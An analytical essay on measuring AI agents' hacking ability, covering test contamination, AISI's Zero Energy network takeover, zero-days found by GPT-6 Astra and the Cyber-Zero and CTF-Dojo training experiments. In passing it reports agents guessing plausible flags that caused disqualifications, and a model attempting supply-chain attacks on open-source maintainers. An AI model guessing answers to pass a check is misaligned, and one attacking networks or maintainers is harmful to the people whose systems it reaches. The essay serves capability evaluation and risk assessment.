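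Most of these conditions affect how dangerous the models would be in practice, not whether they had seen a solution. One exception is that the network's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. If one of those updates fixed a flaw that the agents used, and a model had trained on the announcement, the flaw wasn't new to that model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so there was little time for it to have trained on such an announcement.

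Familiarity with similar networks is more likely to have helped the models. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made ranges for testing AI systems. Models trained on ranges like these could get useful practice for Zero Energy without ever seeing it. That would be distributional contamination if it let them skip the intended reasoning, but it could also be how they learned to attack networks.

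The 12 successes also came from 12 attempts at the same network, Zero Energy. If the true success rate there were 78%, a model would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher. The rate on a different network could be much lower, or higher if the network is poorly defended. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search.

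AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

### Real systems with real flaws

Zero Energy was still a network built for a test. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests agents on phones, routers, databases and other systems that people actually use, with no planted flaws. Each challenge specifies the system, the agent's starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file. The agent can get a hidden flag only by achieving the goal, so a program can verify success without anyone deciding in advance how the agent should do it.

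Because nobody planted a flaw, the testers may not know whether a challenge has a solution. An agent may fail because it missed a flaw or because there was no usable flaw to find. A score of 50% on FrontierCyber could therefore be close to the best possible score or far below it.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty before testing:

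| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance, but the predictions of difficulty look poor. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and says it adjusts them after seeing the results. The Hard score therefore isn't a reliable measure of the share of truly hard problems that a model can solve.

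The Elite result is more consistent, since neither model solved any, but there were probably few Elite challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they fit the totals of 34 and 86 only if fewer than about 30 of the 226 challenges are Elite. If there were 25, a model with a 10% chance of solving each would still have about a 7% chance of solving none.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's view that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the same model. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

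The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it had some protections switched off and nobody defending it. Irregular's Elite challenges are the ones it expected to be hardest, given how closely experts had already examined the software and how strong its protections were. A model could break into a carefully configured company network and still fail against a fully protected phone.

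### Why nobody could have copied a zero-day

While attempting FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Irregular describes three of them in general terms. One let an attacker run commands on a server through a widely used database system. Another let an attacker run code inside part of a common browser, although Irregular had turned off a protection that would normally contain the damage. The third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

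These flaws are the strongest evidence that agents can solve problems whose answers weren't in their training data. When someone publishes a description of a flaw, the software's maker usually learns of it and releases a fix. If a flaw still works in the latest version and the maker didn't know about it, the model very probably had no published solution to remember or look up. The database flaw, for example, worked in the latest release at the time of Irregular's test.

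This reasoning could fail if someone had described the flaw on an obscure forum that the maker never read. It could also fail if a user had reported a crash without realising it was a security problem, which would give a model a clue about where to look. Either could explain a single flaw, but they are poor explanations for several flaws in different products. The maker can help rule them out by checking its old bug reports.

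Even a true zero-day can resemble older flaws. Irregular says that both the database and browser flaws involved memory corruption, in which a program can be made to overwrite its own data. This is one of the oldest and best-documented kinds of security flaw. GPT-6 Astra's training data almost certainly included many examples, so it may have recognised a known kind of mistake in new code. It still had to find the mistake and build a working attack, since nobody had published either.

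Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's own tests also found that the model could discover exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without help. So the finding doesn't depend on Irregular's tasks alone, although OpenAI has an interest in how people see its model.

### Some of the 86 may rest on known flaws

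Some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with flaws that are already public. The agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and a published description could help a lot. Irregular labels these challenges separately from the zero-day ones in the suite, but its report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't break down the model's 86 solves by kind, so they can't all be counted as zero-days.

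Known flaws could also exaggerate the difference between the models. If GPT-6 Astra had a later training cutoff than GPT-5.6 Sol, its training data could have included flaws that became public in between. This is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because GPT-6 Astra also found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

FrontierCyber is also vulnerable to temporal contamination. Once a software maker announces a fix for a flaw, a challenge that tested whether an agent could discover the flaw instead tests whether it can exploit a known one. Irregular therefore saves dated copies of the whole suite, called snapshots, and compares models only if it tested them on the same snapshot at the same time. According to Irregular, results aren't comparable if one model was tested in June and another in September, even on the same snapshot, because some of the flaws may have become public between the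 two runs.

Results on another test suggest that the age of a flaw can matter a great deal. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered attacks on the older flaws, or the newer ones may have been harder to exploit. OpenAI built the new version because the old one could no longer tell strong models apart, so it had reason to want a harder test.

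### The cost of secrecy

Irregular keeps its private environments and task designs secret so that models can't train on them. For FrontierCyber, secrecy is also a safety measure, because publishing a successful run could show attackers how to exploit an unfixed flaw. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a task is original, whether its difficulty rating is reasonable, or whether the agent could have got the flag in an unintended way. The database left open in the Wiz test was this kind of mistake, and readers know about it only because the testers found and reported it.

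Irregular's report on its tests of GPT-6 Astra omits details it could have included without revealing any tasks. It doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge or the token budget, so readers can't tell how much effort "at least once" involved. Irregular also doesn't say whether OpenAI may keep the prompts, which affects how private the tasks will be for later models.

Irregular also works with the companies whose models it tests. It evaluated GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, and in its report it thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". A tester that relies on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It's hard to say whether this would raise or lower scores, because a high score makes a model look both more capable and more dangerous. It is more likely to affect which results the tester publishes and how it describes them.

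AISI is a government body and doesn't sell its tests, but it too needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a model before release and with the safeguards off. So far, it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no comparison with other developers' models.

Evaluators can disclose some details of a private test without making the whole test unusable. Irregular has published the methodology behind CyScenarioBench and promised to publish one of its private challenges in full, so only that challenge would stop being private. AISI released a technical report on Zero Energy that covers the configuration error. An evaluator could also let an outside expert inspect its tasks and traces under a confidentiality agreement.

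Zero-days have an advantage over private puzzles because they no longer need to be kept secret once the maker fixes the flaw. Irregular says it is telling the organisations responsible for the software about all the flaws GPT-6 Astra found. Once those organisations publish fixes, outside experts can confirm that the flaws were real and judge how closely they resemble earlier ones. The experts would still need to see the agent's traces to check that it found the flaws without human help.

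## What does solving an unseen challenge show?

An agent that finds a zero-day, or solves a puzzle in the first minutes of a live competition, almost certainly didn't copy the answer. But it may do well only on problems that resemble its training data, or it may be able to investigate nearly any system. Defending against the first kind of agent would be very different from defending against the second.

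### Three readings of a solve

Suppose an agent solves the baker puzzle without having seen it before, and a tester then writes three more puzzles to find out what the agent can do.

- **Matching a template.** A gardener locks a message with the hour of the day, so there are 24 possible keys instead of 31. An agent can solve this by reusing its baker script with one number changed.
- **Recombining familiar techniques.** A clockmaker locks a message with the date and a secret word, and the clockmaker's website accidentally reveals the word in an error message. Both weaknesses are well known, but the agent has to notice that it needs both and use them in the right order.
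- **General security skill.** A locksmith invents a cipher with far too many keys to try, and no published attack fits it. The agent has to experiment with the cipher until it finds a weakness that nobody has described.

There is no sharp line between these abilities, and one agent may use all of them on different challenges. An agent with any of them would solve the gardener's puzzle, so solving it doesn't show which one the agent used. The same is true of most of the rewritten challenges described earlier, because they change names and numbers, as the gardener's puzzle does with the baker's. Include Security thinks that easier competition challenges are mostly small variations on older ones, so solving those doesn't show this either.

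Shao and colleagues describe something close to template matching in a case study of Smug Dino, a 2023 web puzzle. The puzzle's title and description hint at request smuggling, a known way to sneak a hidden request past a web server. The researchers read 31 runs by agents using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When a hint page didn't work as the agents expected, nearly all of them fell back on standard web attacks, and those using GPT-4 ran a general-purpose scanner in 76% of runs. The GPT-4 agents found the flag in 47% of runs, usually after spotting signs of smuggling in the server's responses. No agent referred to any of the five solutions on GitHub. The agents were following a routine that suits many web puzzles, and probably not a remembered solution.

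The Zero Energy network had no planted attack route, so GPT-6 Astra's takeover of it is hard to explain as template matching. The zero-days the model found on FrontierCyber are consistent with recombination, since at least two were well-known kinds of mistake that nobody had reported in that code.

Too little detail has been published about either test for outsiders to judge whether any of the ideas were as new as the locksmith's cipher would require. But a lot of professional hacking probably also recombines known ideas, so an agent that can only do that could still do serious damage.

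### When does learning become contamination?

It is accepted that human players learn from write-ups. The organisers of BSidesSF publish write-ups and source code after each event, which is partly why Include Security recommends the competition. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, OtterSec worries that players now learn too little, because new players can compete only by letting AI solve the challenges they would once have practised on.

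Reading write-ups of other challenges gives a player experience, but reading the write-up of the challenge they are attempting spoils it. Many cases fall in between, such as a write-up of the same flaw in a puzzle with a different story. Whether these count as contamination depends, as with the private mail-server challenge described earlier, on whether the tester wants to show that an agent can exploit known flaws or find unreported ones. Even in a test of finding unreported flaws, remembering descriptions of other flaws is ordinary learning.

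Testers can also check how widely training on some challenges improves a model's performance on others. If it helps only with challenges from the same benchmark, as may have happened in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the improvement looks like distributional contamination. If it also helps with challenges that other people wrote for other events, the model has gained something closer to what people get from practice.

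Models are also trained on far more text than people read. One training set described below contains 6,188 write-ups, which a person reading one per working day would take about 25 years to finish. A challenge that seems unusual to human players may resemble dozens in a model's training data. Solving it is therefore weaker evidence of original thinking in a model than in a person.

### Two training experiments

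Two experiments tested whether models that train on some hacking puzzles get better at others. The first, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025), turned write-ups of hacking challenges into simulated practice runs. The researchers couldn't run the original challenges, so they had one language model play a hacker and another play the computer. The computer model had the write-up and the flag. It made up plausible output for each command and gave a hint when the hacker model got stuck. The hacker model saw only the challenge description and was instructed to make mistakes on purpose. The researchers trained several open models on 9,464 of these runs.

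The same researchers used real challenges for the second experiment, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They took 658 challenges from an archive kept by pwn.college, a hacking-education site at Arizona State University, rebuilt them automatically, and had two existing models attempt them. These "teacher" models solved 274, and the researchers trained new models on 486 of the successful runs.

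The largest model in both experiments was Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 challenges) | 60.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 | 20.3% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The overall gains are 13.1 points for Cyber-Zero and 11.6 for CTF-Dojo. The Cyber-Zero figure may be too high, because the paper is inconsistent about the untrained model's score. Another table lists that score as 22.0%, and the text mentions an average gain of only 6.2 points. But two smaller Qwen3 models gained 9.0 and 10.5 points, so the training very probably helped.

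For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues left write-ups from the competitions that supplied the three benchmarks out of the training data. Excluding whole competitions is a good precaution because it also removes write-ups that list a test challenge under an unfamiliar title. Qwen3's original training data may have included some of the test challenges, but Qwen3 without the Cyber-Zero training would have had the same advantage.

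The CTF-Dojo precautions were weaker. Zhuo and colleagues say they removed three challenges by hand because the benchmarks covered them. But at least 11 names in their list of training challenges also appear in Shao and colleagues' list for NYU CTF Bench, including "almost_xor", "grumpcheck" and "Forgery". Nine of the 11 come from the 2017 CSAW competition, and pwn.college's *CSAW 2017 Quals* shows that the archive contains them. The archive also contains "Pilot", another NYU CTF Bench challenge, which isn't in the training list and may be one of the three they removed.

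The teacher models solved six of the 11 overlapping challenges, so Qwen3 probably trained on solutions to six of the challenges it was tested on. After training, it solved about 37 more challenges. If six of those came from the overlap, the overall gain would fall from 11.6 to about 9.7 points. The effect could be much larger on NYU CTF Bench alone, where the overlap could account for more than half of the increase from 9 to 20 solves.

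Some of the improvement came from better working habits, such as less repetition. Qwen3-32B repeated the same action three times in a row in 17.4% of runs before the Cyber-Zero training and 7.4% afterwards. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 46.4% to 19.2%.

Zhuo and colleagues also had a model write each practice run in a single pass, which produced runs with fewer mistakes. Training on these lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's InterCode-CTF score from 55.0% to 34.1%, while training on the runs with more mistakes raised it to 73.6%. If the model had mainly been learning solutions, the single-pass runs should have helped too. It seems to have gained more from examples of getting stuck and recovering, which are useful on almost any challenge.

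Neither experiment can show whether the models also learned to recombine techniques or just learned more templates. The researchers could find out by sorting the test challenges by similarity to the training ones. If the models improved only on the close matches, that would suggest template matching.

The CTF-Dojo experiment also measured how much an agent benefits from having a write-up, with the flag removed, in its instructions. Across six models, the average number of solves rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 challenges had a matching write-up, so nearly all of the 49 extra solves must have come from those. The write-ups therefore produced an extra solve on about a third of the challenges that had one. A write-up remembered from training would probably help less than one the agent can reread.

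### How much should one solve count?

Testers often can't be sure that a challenge was unseen. We can calculate how much evidence a solve provides in that case by comparing two imaginary agents. The Reciter can solve a challenge only if it trained on the solution, and then it succeeds half the time. The Solver has the same chance of recalling a solution, but it can also solve 60% of challenges without recall.

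Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the solution to a challenge was in the training data:

- The Reciter's chance of solving it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- The Solver has the same 0.05 chance of succeeding by recall. In the other 0.95 of cases it succeeds 60% of the time, which adds 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Its total chance is 0.62.
- A solve is therefore 0.62 / 0.05 = 12.4 times as likely from the Solver.

If the tester thought beforehand that the two agents were equally likely, the odds are now about 12 to 1 in favour of the Solver. If the tester thought the Reciter was four times as likely, the odds now favour the Solver by about 3 to 1.

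Now suppose the chance of exposure is 0.8, as it might be for a famous old puzzle. The Reciter's chance of solving the puzzle is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the Solver's is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The ratio is only 1.9, so one solve hardly helps the tester decide between the two.

Several solves can be much stronger evidence than one, depending on how the challenges might have leaked. If four solved challenges each have a 0.1 chance of exposure, and these chances are independent, the ratio is 12.4⁴, or about 23,600 to 1.

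But challenges often leak together, for instance when a crawler copies a whole benchmark from GitHub. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that all four leaked and a 0.9 chance that none did:

- The Reciter needs the leak and then four successful recalls. Its chance is 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625.
- If the set leaked, the Solver's chance on each challenge is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, or 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 for all four. If it didn't leak, the chance for all four is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296.
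- The Solver's overall chance is 0.1 × 0.4096 + 0.9 × 0.1296 = 0.158, about 25 times the Reciter's.

Even ten solves out of ten from such a set would give only about 166 to 1, so four solves from four unrelated sources are much better evidence than ten from one benchmark.

Testers have to count failures too. With independent exposures, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.4. If the agent solved four challenges and failed six, the odds fall from 23,600 to 1 to about 97 to 1. A company that reports only the four solves makes the evidence look over 200 times stronger than it is.

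All these inputs are invented, and the Solver could be using any of the three abilities described earlier. To tell a template matcher from an agent with general skill, the tester needs puzzles that the skilled agent is much more likely to solve. If both would solve the gardener's puzzle 90% of the time, a solve gives odds of 1 to 1, however carefully the tester kept the puzzle secret. If the template matcher would solve the locksmith's puzzle 5% of the time and the skilled agent 30%, a solve gives odds of 6 to 1 in favor of the skilled agent.

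### What still defeats agents?

If agents fail mostly on challenges with few write-ups, their successes on other challenges may depend on familiar examples. But a study of DeepRed, a benchmark from April 2026, found that agents can also do badly on challenges with public write-ups.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* tested ten models on ten practice machines from the website HackMyVM. The researchers used write-ups of how to solve each machine to divide the challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the others completed between 5% and 22%. Some write-ups may have been in the training data, but they evidently weren't enough for the models to complete most of the checkpoints.

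The researchers blame the agents' failures more on poor planning and memory than on missing knowledge. The agents could use the standard tools, and made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, many repeated commands that had already failed, or started over because they hadn't saved their results. Some looked for the final flag before getting the administrator access they needed to read it.

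The study also suggests that agents do better on common types of attack, but its results support this only weakly. Five of the ten machines follow a standard pattern, combining a flaw in a website with a way to gain more access from inside. Agents completed about 20% of the checkpoints on these and 15% on the other five. Two of the standard machines, HelpDesk and Nexus, were among the four hardest.

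These results don't show what the best agents can do now. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, each run stopped after 60 steps, and every model used the same general-purpose harness. Testing all ten models once on all ten machines cost about $70, or 70 cents a run. By comparison, a typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168.

Include Security reported in April 2026 on which challenges still gave agents trouble. At BSidesSF, these were a few puzzles that involved researching people or places from public sources. Agents still couldn't solve most challenges by themselves at harder competitions, such as DEF CON. Players from a former top team named three kinds that resist models:

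- **Guess-heavy puzzles**, where the player has to hit on what the author was thinking.
- **Attacks on symmetric ciphers**, which use the same key to lock and unlock a message. The players thought these hold up better because there are fewer write-ups.
- **The internals of poorly documented software**, especially when the documentation contradicts the code.

This is informal testimony, and agents have improved since April. All three kinds of challenge probably have less relevant training data, but they may also be hard for other reasons. People dislike guess-heavy puzzles too, because the files don't contain enough information to work out the answer. Attacks on ciphers may have few write-ups because few players can solve them. Poorly documented software takes a lot of reading, which uses up an agent's budget.

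The traces can help a tester choose between these causes:

| Cause of failure | What the trace is likely to show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training data | The agent understands the system but never tries the right technique | A write-up of a similar challenge |
| Small budget | The agent is still making progress when the run ends | More steps, tokens or attempts |
| Long task | The agent forgets what it found and repeats work | A harness that keeps notes and plans |
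| Poor tools | The agent knows what to do but can't do it | The missing tool |
| Unfair puzzle | The agent tries sensible ideas, as human players did | A hint from the author |

*ritsec 2026*, by an organiser of that competition, reports that models often guess a plausible flag when they can't solve a challenge quickly. Such guesses led to most of the event's disqualifications. An agent that starts guessing has probably run out of ideas, so a larger budget alone may not help.

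Some failures have nothing to do with the agent. While preparing the benchmarks for Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues found 17 challenges they couldn't use. Most relied on servers that were gone or that they couldn't set up, and two had flags in images that a text-only model couldn't read. Leaving these challenges in would add 17 failures that more training data couldn't prevent.

### A test for missing training data

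A tester could find out whether missing training data causes failures by comparing challenges that people found equally hard, some of which they wrote about more than others. The tester would need a generous budget, good tools and a separate comparison for each level of difficulty.

Popular challenges may get more write-ups because they are clearer or better made, which could make them easier for agents too. Challenges from after the model's training cutoff provide a check, because their write-ups came too late to be in the training data. Here are some made-up results for challenges that 10% to 20% of human teams solved:

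| Challenges from | Few write-ups | Many write-ups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| After the cutoff | 30% | 38% | 8 points |

The 8-point difference can't come from training on the write-ups, so it must come from something else about the challenges. Subtracting it leaves 12 points as an estimate of how much that training helped. If the two differences were equal, training on those write-ups probably wouldn't matter much.

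This test would need roughly 500 challenges in each of the four groups to detect a 12-point effect reliably. For a current model, the tester would also have to pay people to attempt the newer challenges without AI, because public solve rates now include teams that use agents.

The test also measures only the effect of write-ups of the challenge itself. To explain why agents struggle with symmetric ciphers, the tester would have to count write-ups of similar attacks on other challenges.

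An experiment could answer that question more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on all the Cyber-Zero practice runs. They could train a second copy on the same set, but replace the runs about symmetric ciphers with an equal amount of practice on other topics. They would then test both copies on the same new cipher challenges, so differences in difficulty couldn't explain the result. The original model would already know something about ciphers, so the experiment would measure only the effect of the extra cipher examples.

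### Two errors in risk assessment

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, while a small elicitation budget can make it look less capable, and both can affect the same score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 challenges, but it recalled the solutions to 15 of them and couldn't have solved those otherwise. With a larger budget, it would have solved another 20 without recalling the solutions. With that budget, it would score about 55 on 100 unseen challenges of the same difficulty. The original score of 50 is close to this only because the two errors nearly cancel.

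Suppose a newer model could solve 60 challenges without recall, and its developer kept the test out of the training data. On the same small budget it solves 20 fewer, scoring 40, so it looks weaker than the older model even though it is stronger.

The budget can have a very large effect, as GPT-4o's jump from 26 to 79 solves on InterCode-CTF suggests, although better prompts also contributed. Repeated attempts alone can turn a rare success into a likely one. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

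The budget for testing a model with downloadable weights should arguably include some extra training. CTF-Dojo improved Qwen3-32B by roughly ten points by training it on only 486 practice runs, and an attacker could do something similar. A developer who tests only the original model could underestimate what people will be able to do with it, and can't recall the weights after release.

An overestimate might also lead a developer to withhold a useful model, or lead defenders to prepare for new kinds of attack when the model can only repeat old ones.

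Which error matters more depends on what the tester wants to show. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the tester needs to give it a generous budget. Contamination matters less here because it usually makes a model look more capable. Failure even on challenges with public solutions is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

To show that a model has an ability, the tester mainly needs to rule out contamination, because a success on a small budget still counts. DeepRed's 35% is weak evidence of what the models can do, because they may have trained on the write-ups, and of what they can't do, because the budget was small.
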